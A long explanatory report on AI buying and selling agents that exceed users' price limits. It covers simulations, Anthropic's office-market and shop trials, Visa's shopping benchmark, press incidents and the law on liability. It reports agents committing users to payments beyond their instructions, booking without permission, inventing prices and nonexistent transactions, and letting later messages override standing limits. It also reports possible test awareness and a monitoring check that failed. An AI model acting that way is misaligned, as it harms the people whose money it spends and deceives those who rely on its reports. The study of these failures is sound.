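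The effects also varied with the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent ranks emergency-room patients by whether they have insurance, while deaths and messages from administrators push it to rank them by medical need. Most models recovered from an inherited history much better in this simulation than in the stock simulation. The researchers think its simpler choices may explain this, though models may also have different preferences about patients and stocks. If drift changes this much between two similarly designed simulations, neither gives a good estimate of drift in bargaining.

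The bargaining experiments give little evidence that agents break limits because they forget them. Bergemann and colleagues ran negotiations far shorter than the contexts in the drift studies, and the agents rarely broke their limits. In *TERMS-Bench*, agents made offers that breached the limit even when constantly reminded of it. Forgetting may still matter for an agent that negotiates for days, or that has to remember a limit from an earlier conversation.

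### Errors in sums and running totals

An arithmetic error is unlikely to explain a simple breach, such as agreeing to pay $465 when the limit is $450. A model that can carry on a ten-round negotiation can almost certainly tell which number is larger. Such errors are more likely when the agent has to calculate the total before comparing it with the limit, for example by adding delivery charges or multiplying a unit price by a quantity.

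Arithmetic errors or a willingness to give in may explain some of the loss-making contracts that weaker models signed in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations. An experiment could separate the two causes by giving half the agents the finished calculation and leaving the other half to work it out. If the agents given the calculation stopped signing loss-making contracts, the cause was arithmetic errors.

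*TERMS-Bench* comes close to this comparison by accident, because its software does the calculation for prices the agent might accept but not for prices it proposes. Nearly all the violations were in proposals, which is consistent with arithmetic errors but doesn't prove that they were the cause.

There is little evidence that larger numbers cause more breaches. Bergemann and colleagues grouped the feasible cases by price for both the Qwen and the commercial models and found no consistent trend in either. Each price group for the Qwen models had only 80 cases, so three breaches change the breach rate by almost 4 percentage points, and only a large effect would have been visible.

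An agent can also get a total wrong by adding up the wrong things. In some of the stock simulations, the agent was instructed to prioritise low emissions at first and return to pursuing profit once it reached a certain threshold. Most of the newer models recognised the change. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch, they often applied the profit goal only to new purchases and kept the old green stocks, although the instructions covered the entire budget.

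The wording of the instructions explained part of this failure. In the test where models inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift, Menon and colleagues compared instructions with and without an explicit statement that the budget included stocks already held. GPT-5-mini struggled without the statement but consistently followed the goal with it. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all. Similarly, an agent given $600 for a camera and a lens could spend $445 on the camera and then treat the full $600 as available for the lens. Stating that the $445 counts towards the total might help, but the stock results suggest that it won't help every model.

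### Instructions that pull in different directions

An agent told to "secure this camera" and "spend at most $450" can do both only if some seller will take $450. A person would probably read the limit as a condition on the purchase, but the wording doesn't require that reading, and a model may treat the purchase as the real task.

Breaches cluster in no-deal cases, which fits this explanation because the two instructions conflict there. But an agent that raised its offer after every refusal would produce the same pattern. To isolate the effect of the conflict, a researcher could keep the sellers and limits the same and change only the stated goal, from "buy it if the price is right" to "make sure you get it".

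Menon and colleagues tested conflicting instructions in the stock simulation. The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, told the agent to maximise profit. A user message immediately afterwards told it to minimise emissions. No stakeholders complained, so the conflict came only from the two instructions. The researchers ran each model ten times and counted a run as following the system prompt if its average drift score was below 0.2.

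GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. Both versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Extended reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to follow the system prompt but didn't do the same for Gemini. Menon and colleagues suggest that the models may be trying to help the user, or may have noticed that they were in a test and wanted to appear flexible. In some transcripts the models mention being tested, but no one has checked either explanation.

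The experiment shows that some models let a later message from the user override a standing instruction. This is a bigger concern for a purchasing department than for a private shopper. A shopper spending their own money is free to raise the limit, so following the later message isn't obviously a mistake. But if a company set the limit, the agent is wrong to ignore it at the request of an employee who has no authority to change it.

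It doesn't show that a seller could do the same. The stakeholders' complaints also reached the agent as user messages, and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted them for 30 steps in the stock simulation, even though a single direct instruction to change goals usually succeeded. A seller who pleads that $465 is barely above cost may therefore have less effect than one whose message looks like a new instruction from the buyer's own user. This is an inference from portfolio management, but it would be easy to test by having the seller send both kinds of message to the same buying agents.

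## Trials with real money and tests of shopping agents

No one lost real money when a simulated agent paid $465 against a $450 limit. Anthropic has since let agents trade real goods in its offices, and the payment company Visa has tested agents on shopping tasks that resemble a real purchase. These trials add people who own the goods, customers who try to trick the shop, and shoppers who don't say everything they want. But neither company's main account includes a count of deals that exceeded a user's price limit.

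### An office market run by agents

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude, the company's language model, buy and sell personal belongings for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, what they would charge and pay, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers shaped the instructions for that employee's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the employee later received a gift card worth $100 plus the agent's sales, minus its purchases.

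The agents traded for a week on Slack, the office messaging service, without going back to their users for approval. Anthropic notes that it wouldn't recommend this outside an experiment. The agents listed over 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so most items went unsold. An agent that disliked a price could look at another listing, whereas each simulated agent had only one counterpart.

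Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees exchanged goods only for the deals in one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't know which market was real until they had answered a survey. So Haiku never spent anyone's money, though it bargained over real belongings at prices their owners had chosen.

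### Whether the employees' prices were binding

Anthropic doesn't say in its main text or footnotes whether the prices from the interviews were binding. The footnotes mention sellers' "minimum acceptable prices", which sound like limits. But they don't specify whether the instructions forbade an agent to go below its minimum, whether any agent did, or whether software would have stopped an agent from spending more than its $100.

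Anthropic evidently has the data to count breaches by sellers. One of its analyses uses the share of the gap between the asking price and the minimum that the selling agent captured:

share = (sale price − minimum price) ÷ (asking price − minimum price)

If an owner asks $60 and would accept $40, the owner's share of the $20 gap is 0.5 for a sale at $50 and −0.25 for a sale at $35. Any negative share would mean a sale below the owner's minimum. The published result covers only whether owners who wanted aggressive bargaining captured a larger share.

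In the most striking example, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one market, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65 in another. Without the owner's minimum price, it is hard to judge whether Haiku kept to the limit. If the owner would have accepted $30, Haiku got a poor price but kept to the limit, whereas if the owner wanted at least $50, Haiku breached it.

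Finding no breaches in this market's 186 deals would not prove much either, because an agent that breaches 1.6 percent of the time would still have none about one time in twenty. Every model in Bergemann and colleagues' simulated tournament breached less than 1 percent of the time when a deal was possible, so the real-goods market was too small to show whether agents breach more often there than in simulation.

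Some agents carelessly disclosed their users' limits. The bike buyer's agent announced in its listing that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent then asked for about $75, and they settled on $65. Another agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and said in the same message that it could spend up to $5. These agents represented colleagues in a market that Anthropic hadn't tried to make competitive, and a shop might have used the information to charge more.

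### Worse deals that users didn't notice

Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals each. Some of the price advantage may come from Opus choosing better opportunities, because the agents decided whom to deal with.

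Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 advantage of an Opus buyer, probably in part because the two groups of deals involved different items.

The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

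That last comparison is weak evidence, because a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with both no preference and a moderate preference for Opus that a sample of 28 people is too small to reveal. People may also care more about getting the right item than about saving $2. Still, the employees saw their results from all four markets side by side, while an ordinary user sees only one purchase and has nothing to compare it with.

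Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much. Anthropic found that it had no significant effect on what buyers paid or on whether sellers made a sale. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which explains almost all of the difference. This suggests that the price a user gives may matter more than the tone of the instructions, though people with better items would ask for more anyway.

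A price limit also can't prevent a pointless purchase. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard that he already owned.

### A shop that sold below cost

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent was the seller, running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the first phase in early 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, using Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers on Slack. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

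Many of the losses came from not knowing what things cost. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without research. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes that were then to be sold for less than the agent had paid. For a shop that wants to make money, an item's cost is roughly the price limit. The agent hadn't worked out what that limit was, so it wasn't deliberately ignoring it.

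Employees also talked the agent into issuing numerous discount codes, and it then let other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. A discounted sale can still be profitable, since a $3 drink that cost $1.50 makes 75 cents at 25 percent off. But the agent gave some items away at a total loss, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

One employee questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop where 99 percent of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and later announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent relied on notes. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the agent's main difficulties. Forgetting is therefore a more plausible cause of this reversal than of one in a ten-round negotiation. But the agent could also have remembered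 the plan and given in to the next person who asked.

Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This guess fits the discounts better than the idea that Claude was trying to close as many sales as possible. In that case, it would have ordered the drinks when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, but it only said it would keep the request in mind.

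### What changed in the later phase

In the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The inventory system now always showed the agent what it had paid for each item. The agent's instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, which makes sense because an agent needs to know its costs to keep its prices above them.

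Giving the agent a manager worked less well. The manager, a second Claude agent, set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But the manager refused more than a hundred requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

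So a record of sale prices would have made the shop look more disciplined than it was. Suppose a cube costs the shop $40, a customer buys it for $60, and the agent later refunds the $60 without taking the cube back. The recorded sale price is still $20 above cost, but the shop has lost $40.

The trial also can't show which change reduced the discounts, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and the staff had grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic says better instructions also helped. A fair comparison would have needed two shops with the same customers and only one difference between them.

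Even the improved agents nearly accepted a cost that no price limit covered. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and the manager suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price turned out higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, so at $1 a pound it would owe $140 without selling any onions. The manager called the idea brilliant and withdrew it only when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

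Many of these customers were trying to make the agent fail, which most of the simulations didn't include. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try, and they also found ways to get free goods. The trial shows that persistent people can get a selling agent to give money away, but not how often, because the company doesn't report how many attempts people made or how many succeeded.

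### Visa's test of 22 shopping models

Visa (2026) tested 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, such as finding a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. The customer was also an AI agent (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). It volunteered only some of its requirements, so the model had to ask for the rest. A model passed only if it uncovered every requirement and made the right decision, which was to buy nothing if no product suited the customer.

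Each model tried each task three times, and the models failed 42.8 percent of the 990 runs. The best models passed 82.2 percent of their runs and the worst passed 28.9 percent. Roberts reports that a Google Gemini model and a Meta model tied for first, a Claude model came third at 76 percent, and an OpenAI model came sixth at 64 percent.

In 54 percent of the failed runs, or about 229, the model still made a purchase. To rule out lucky guesses, Visa also fails a model that buys without having uncovered all the requirements, so some of these customers may have got exactly the TV they needed.

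Visa doesn't say in its announcement how many of the 229 failures concerned price. Any purchase over budget would count as a failure, so this happened in at most 23 percent of runs. The real figure is probably much lower, because the budget was only one of several requirements. In the TV task, the others included gaming features and support for the format of the family's videos.

In that task, the model also had to find out the customer's budget. If a customer can spend $700 and the model picks a $900 TV without asking about money, the customer has a real problem, but the model hasn't broken a limit that anyone gave it. The test counts this as a failed run, just as it would if the customer had mentioned the $700 and the model had still picked the $900 TV. *EComAgentBench* (2026), another test with hidden requirements, addresses this weakness in shopping tests. It criticises three earlier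 ones for not showing where a failed requirement came from. In its own tasks, a requirement can come from the request, the customer's profile or the answer to a question.

Visa found that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 percent of their runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4 percent. The scoring guarantees much of this difference, because a model can't pass a run without uncovering every requirement. The result is therefore weak evidence that asking more questions leads to better purchases.

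The results on consistency are more worrying. A model passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2 percent of the time. The totals imply that about 40 percent of successful runs were on tasks that the same model failed at least once. If models are this erratic about budgets too, a user can't infer much about an agent's next purchase from one TV bought within the limit.

The test focuses on finding a product and does not cover checkout or payment, which Visa plans to add. It therefore provides little evidence of how the models would respond to a shop that adds charges at checkout.

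### Budgets for a whole basket

A shopping test can check whether an agent stays within budget separately from everything else. This matters most when one budget covers several items, as in *ComboShoppingBench* and *MemoryArena*.

Suppose an agent with $600 for a camera and a lens buys an ideal pair for $625. The agent would score 67 percent on a test that averages three checks (the right camera, the right lens, and a total within budget). An agent that spent $595 but chose a slightly unsuitable lens would get the same score. The first agent exceeded the user's limit by $25, while the second made a mistake that the user might fix by returning the lens. The test would need to report the budget result separately to show this difference.

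High overall scores in newer tests also don't show how often agents exceed a user's price limit. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market where buying agents deal with independently controlled merchant agents. Across ten models, mean scores ranged from 65.9 to 85.6 percent on 200 tasks covering a broad range of abilities, and from 56.1 to 91.4 percent on another 60 tasks that involve searching a catalogue of 785,022 listings. A score of 85.6 percent doesn't mean that the model overspent in the other 14.4 percent, since an agent can fail a task in many other ways. But the software checks each action before it changes a transaction, and it keeps a record. Comparing such a record with the users' limits would let someone count the offers that exceeded a limit as well as the completed purchases that did.

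Tests in which the agent picks from a catalogue also leave out the pressure of a negotiation, such as a seller claiming that $750 for an $899 camera is below cost or coming back with a "final" offer. None of these trials has a buying agent spend a real user's money while a seller tries to push it past the limit. The office shop came closest, but the agent there was the seller, and the customers applied the pressure.

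A seller's website can cause an agent to overspend even if the seller never argues with it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) keeps the agent's task the same and varies the merchant's website. In its opening example, an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. It reads the whole page of rates but can't tell whether the final charge will fit the budget. With a $450 limit, for example, the page might show $140 a night, or $420 in total, and leave out a fee of $15 a night that brings the bill to $465. Even a model that compares numbers perfectly would overspend if it relied on the $420 figure. Before booking, the agent should find out the full price or ask the user.

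## Reported incidents and who bears the cost

Outside experiments, agents have begun to commit real people to payments and sales they didn't want. Three cases reported in the press come closest to a broken price limit, but it isn't clear in any of them that the user had set one.

### A speaking slot at Davos

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked his AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it got him the slot by agreeing to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The fullest account is in The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story.

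When Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay what the agent had promised, they threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend, far less than the promised sum. It is unclear how much of that €4,000 he would have had to pay anyway.

The agent went against its original instructions, according to The Star, but the article doesn't quote them. Heyneman may have named a maximum, told the agent to spend nothing, or told it to check with him before agreeing to anything. Only the first two are price limits. He couldn't afford the fee, but that doesn't show that he gave the agent a limit.

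Andrew Lee founded the company behind Tasklet, the software Heyneman used. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which puts the fee at $30,000, he explains that such problems can arise when a prompt gives the agent conflicting instructions. If Heyneman asked for a slot and also ruled out any payment, and every slot cost money, the agent faced a no-deal case, the kind in which simulated agents most often broke their limits. But Lee was speaking about such problems in general, and a toolmaker has some interest in blaming the prompt. (He was candid about the product, though. He told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" and that his company doesn't recommend them for shopping.)

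### A non-refundable booking and a cheap keyboard

The other two cases involve Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026 that can browse the web, make purchases and haggle with sellers. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters story from November, draws on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done unasked. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

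Reuters describes that case in one sentence and doesn't report the price or the instructions. The Hungarian site Infostart repeats the account third-hand and adds no details.

"Without permission" suggests a different failure from exceeding a price limit. If the employee had only asked for suggestions, Muse should not have booked even a $90 room on a $150 budget. Nothing in the published account suggests that it went over a stated price.

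Employees also reported that Muse had made up the prices of products they did buy, which cost them money. This could take a purchase over a user's price limit without anyone noticing at the time. If the user sets a limit of $450 and the agent says a camera costs $440 when the shop charges $465, the user will approve a purchase that is $15 over the limit. In other posts, Muse told employees about transactions that had never happened, so an agent's message that it has bought something is poor evidence that it has. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents".

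The keyboard case is better documented. In late September, Matt Robb, a YouTuber in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Muse accepted what Robb called "a lowball price" for a keyboard, gave the buyer his address, and answered "Yep I'm here!" while Robb was out. The price was reportedly CA$15, and The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* adds that Robb hadn't approved it. The buyer waited and left, so Robb lost the sale but kept the keyboard.

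Robb complains that he never approved the price, but he doesn't claim to have set a minimum, so Muse had no limit to break. He also expected Muse to ask him again before anyone visited. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that a standing message setting had let Muse reply to buyers for him, and according to Infostart, Meta says he had authorised the messages.

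Both can be right. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* separates permission for a task from approval of each action within it, and Robb could easily have permitted the task without meaning to approve every action. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) describes a check Meta built for this, in which a second agent monitors what Muse plans to do and makes it ask for authorisation in certain cases. Either the check didn't treat the pickup as one of those cases or it failed, and Robb's screenshots can't show which.

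| Case | What the agent agreed to | Price limit stated? | Known cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos slot | Sponsorship for 24,000 francs | Unclear, as no report quotes the instructions | Nearly €4,000 to attend |
| Airbnb stay | Non-refundable booking | None reported | Not reported |
| Keyboard | Sale at CA$15 | None reported | A lost sale, and a stranger with his address |

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

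Incident reports are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and sometimes of how it happens. The Davos story shows that an agent can negotiate and commit its user to a large sum overnight, before the user can object. The Muse posts describe invented prices and bookings nobody asked for, two failures that the bargaining simulations didn't test.

These reports can't show how often any of this happens. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by November, but nobody outside Meta knows how many bookings it has made. One bad Airbnb booking would be far more alarming out of a hundred than out of a million. Many of the employees' posts also came from a group set up for flagging problems, where bookings that went fine would go unreported.

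Other failures never reach the press, often because the user doesn't notice a bad deal, as in Anthropic's office market. Someone who is charged $455 on a $450 limit may just pay it. The press is much more likely to report a stranger turning up at a seller's building at night than a keyboard sold for $10 too little, so the published cases probably overrepresent bizarre failures relative to small losses.

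### Whether the deal binds the user

Suppose the user sends a friend to buy the camera and tells her to pay at most $450, but she agrees to $465. Lawyers would first look at her actual authority, meaning what she could reasonably believe the user had allowed, and it did not extend to paying $465.

That alone doesn't release the user. If the user's own words or conduct gave the shop good reason to believe that she was allowed to agree to the price, she had apparent authority, and the user owes the shop $465. He can try to recover the extra $15 from her. A price limit that the seller had no way of knowing about therefore gives the user little protection against the seller.

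In law, an agent is a person or organisation that consents to act for someone else, owes them duties and can be sued for breaking those duties. A software agent doesn't meet this definition. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected.

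On that view, the user bought the camera himself, using a tool, and the dispute depends on whether he appeared to accept the shop's price. The answer for a $465 camera is most likely the same as it was with the friend. But he can no longer recover the $15 from whoever exceeded the limit, because a program has no money and owes no duties. He could try to recover it from the developer, but the terms of service may prevent that. Meta's terms, for example, hold users responsible for what Muse does.

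Disclosing the limit might help the user here, even though it can weaken his bargaining position. A shop that has read "I'm not authorised to go above $450" has some reason to doubt an acceptance at $465, but only some. Buyers often name a maximum and then pay more, so a seller is entitled to treat most such claims as bluffing. A statement about authority should therefore count for more than a plain "$450 is my limit".

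Courts have had little chance to apply any of this to a shopper's AI agent. The ruling people usually cite concerns a company's own chatbot. According to Alex Goryachev's website, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt CA$812.02.

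The case is some comfort to buyers, because a shop whose selling agent agrees to a price below its limit probably couldn't get out of the deal by blaming the software. But the small claim the tribunal decided was about misleading information, not a contract made by the chatbot, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The same reasoning works against a buyer who wants to get out of a deal his own agent made.

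### Statutes on automated contracts

US legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every state has adopted in some form except New York, which has its own statute on electronic signatures and records. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. The drafters used the term to mean a tool, not a legal agent.

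Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with a person. So if US law had applied, Heyneman couldn't have escaped the sponsorship just because he was asleep. In their commentary, the drafters anticipated programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

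The Act removes one objection to the contract but doesn't guarantee that a contract exists. A court would still apply the ordinary rules on offer, acceptance and mistake. Similarly, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from refusing to recognise a contract just because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Under the Uniform Act, a person can also cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's automated system and the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it. The rule suits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, but it is a poor fit for an agent that agreed to $465, because the program made the error rather than the individual. Most online shops also show a confirmation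 page, which counts as a chance to correct the error even if the agent clicked straight through.

A buyer can also sometimes escape a contract under the general law of mistake, mainly when the seller knew that something was wrong. The best-known case on trading software is *Quoine v B2C2*. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led automated systems to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the firm that had profited, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. The judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote B2C2's program, and a majority found he hadn't known that such trades would result from a mistake.

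Because those programs followed fixed rules, it made sense to ask what their programmer had in mind. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, so a court would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at what the shop's staff knew. A seller who didn't know the user's limit would see nothing unusual in a price $15 above it. The shop would be in a weaker position if it had worked out which messages make a particular model overspend and sent them on purpose.

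Under the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted in 2024, an automated system's action normally counts as the action of the party using it. But the other side may not rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This exception might have helped Heyneman if the organisers knew that they were texting with a bot and that a tiny startup was unlikely to want a sponsorship of that size. It would do little for the camera buyer. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

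### Why a bad purchase may not be an unauthorised charge

A shopper who can't undo the sale may turn to the card company. The US Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. But use counts as unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A user who connected a card to an agent so that it could shop will struggle to show that a purchase was unauthorised.

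Kiplinger, the personal-finance publisher, compares the agent to someone you hand your credit card to. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as one you authorised. The comparison is legally loose, since a program isn't a person, but the user is no better off if the agent is only a tool, because then the cardholder made the purchase.

The rules for debit cards are even closer to the problem of a price limit. Under the official commentary on the federal rules, a consumer who gives a card or access code to another person is fully liable if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If that person were an AI agent, a $450 limit that existed only in the agent's instructions would not reduce the consumer's liability.

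Credit-card holders can separately dispute billing errors, such as a charge for the wrong amount or for goods that never arrived. The user has a good claim if the agent agreed to $445 and the shop charged $465, but not if the agent agreed to $465, because then the statement is correct. If a thief hijacks the agent to buy things for himself, the case is different because nobody authorized him, though the user may have trouble proving what happened.

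This is an interpretation of rules that legislators wrote for people with plastic cards, and a court or regulator might read them more generously. But KSL, a Salt Lake City broadcaster, reports that several large banks are already warning customers that they may have to pay the charges if they authorised an AI to make purchases and it misunderstood them.

### Target's terms and American Express's cover

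Some companies have set their own rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes, without waiting for the law. Target updated its terms on 22 March 2026, before letting customers shop through Google's Gemini. Once a customer authorises the agent, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, also quotes a warning that Target doesn't guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Customers are responsible for reviewing what the agent does.

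A customer who has accepted these terms can hardly argue later that Target should have doubted the agent's authority to pay $465. A Target spokesperson confirmed that the usual returns policy still applies, so someone whose agent overspends on a camera can send it back. A returns policy doesn't help with a purchase like the Airbnb stay, which was non-refundable.

American Express has announced a service that verifies the identity of AI agents when they make a purchase. The company told CBS News that the service "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error". Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit-card provider that currently offers such protection.

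The two policies are compatible. A customer could owe Target the full $465 under its terms and still get the money back from American Express, whose cover determines whether the customer or the card company ends up paying.

The cover applies only to specified agents and eligible customers, and the published statement doesn't define "agent error". Paying $465 on a $450 limit looks like an error if the user can show that the limit was $450. Overpaying within the limit is much less clearly an error. The cover is for card charges, but Heyneman's agent promised a sponsorship fee in a text conversation, so he had a bill and no card charge to dispute.

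In practice, the difficulty with a claim is likely to be proving what limit the user set. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to keep their receipts and a record of the instructions, spending limits and approvals they gave the agent. A chat log containing the words "no more than $450 including shipping" would make a claim far easier to prove than the user's memory alone.

### The banks' warning, and rules in Europe

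On 22 September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One and New Zealand's ASB warned that shopping agents are advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* quotes their report, which describes customers as keen on the technology but worried that agents "may buy the wrong thing or spend too much". Customers also don't know whether they will be protected or whom to approach when something goes wrong.

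This is evidence of what customers fear, not of how often agents overspend. The banks also have a stake in the argument. They handle the disputes, and one of the risks they list is that agents will steer shoppers towards other payment methods, which they describe as less well protected. One proposal they plan to take to policymakers would require disclosure when an AI agent is involved in a transaction. That would make it harder for a shop to claim it thought it was dealing with a person.

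Official guidance has not kept up with AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission advice that ConsumerAffairs passes on, such as paying by credit card and looking up the seller, is for online shopping in general. Shoppers in Britain and the EU also have to rely on older rules, but some of those are more useful against an overspending agent than the equivalent US rules.

In both places a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. For online payments, the bank often has to get the customer's approval for a specific amount and payee. A user who taps "approve" on €465 has authorised €465, whatever the agent's instructions were. The approval step does at least show the user the amount before they pay.

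EU and UK rules let payers claim a refund within eight weeks if they approved a payment through a merchant without an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. A claim would probably fail for a charge €15 over a limit but might succeed for one ten times the usual size. It is unsettled whether giving an AI agent a card counts as this kind of approval.

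The simplest remedy is the right of consumers in the EU and UK to cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. A camera buyer there needn't prove what the limit was or that the agent broke it. The right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers, such as most sellers on Facebook Marketplace, or accommodation for fixed dates, so it wouldn't have applied to the Airbnb booking.

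## How to measure whether an agent keeps to a limit

As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 went over its limit in 2.73 percent of all the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues ran, but in only 0.10 percent of the no-deal cases that Bergemann and colleagues ran. No-deal cases are the hardest kind, so we would expect the second rate to be higher than the first.

Two other models were buyers in both experiments, and their rates also differ:

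| Buyer | Zhu and colleagues, all negotiations | Bergemann and colleagues, feasible cases | Bergemann and colleagues, no-deal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.45% | 0.10% |

The two sets of results also rank the three models differently. Over all 3,000 purchases that each model attempted for Bergemann and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 breached the limit 10 times, GPT-4.1 7 times and o3 twice. Those counts are small, but a firm looking for the model that best keeps to a limit would choose o3 from these results and DeepSeek-V3 from the other set.

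### Different denominators make the gap wider

Zhu and colleagues define their rate for buyers as

out-of-budget rate = *N*over ÷ *N*

where *N*over is the number of negotiations in which the final accepted price exceeds the budget, and *N* is the number of negotiations attempted. The rate for sellers has the same form, with sales below the wholesale cost on top. Bergemann and colleagues also divide by all negotiations, including those that end without a deal, but they calculate separate rates for feasible and no-deal cases.

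The rate of 2.73 percent therefore includes many negotiations in which o3 had plenty of money. All of o3's roughly 61 breaches came at the three lower budgets, where its rate was about 4.5 percent. Only the lowest budget creates no-deal cases, and if all 61 breaches happened there, the rate in those 450 negotiations was 13.6 percent. Breaches generally became more common as the budget fell, so o3's no-deal rate was probably between 4.5 and 13.6 percent. That is at least 45 times its rate in the other experiment, compared with 27 times using the published figures.

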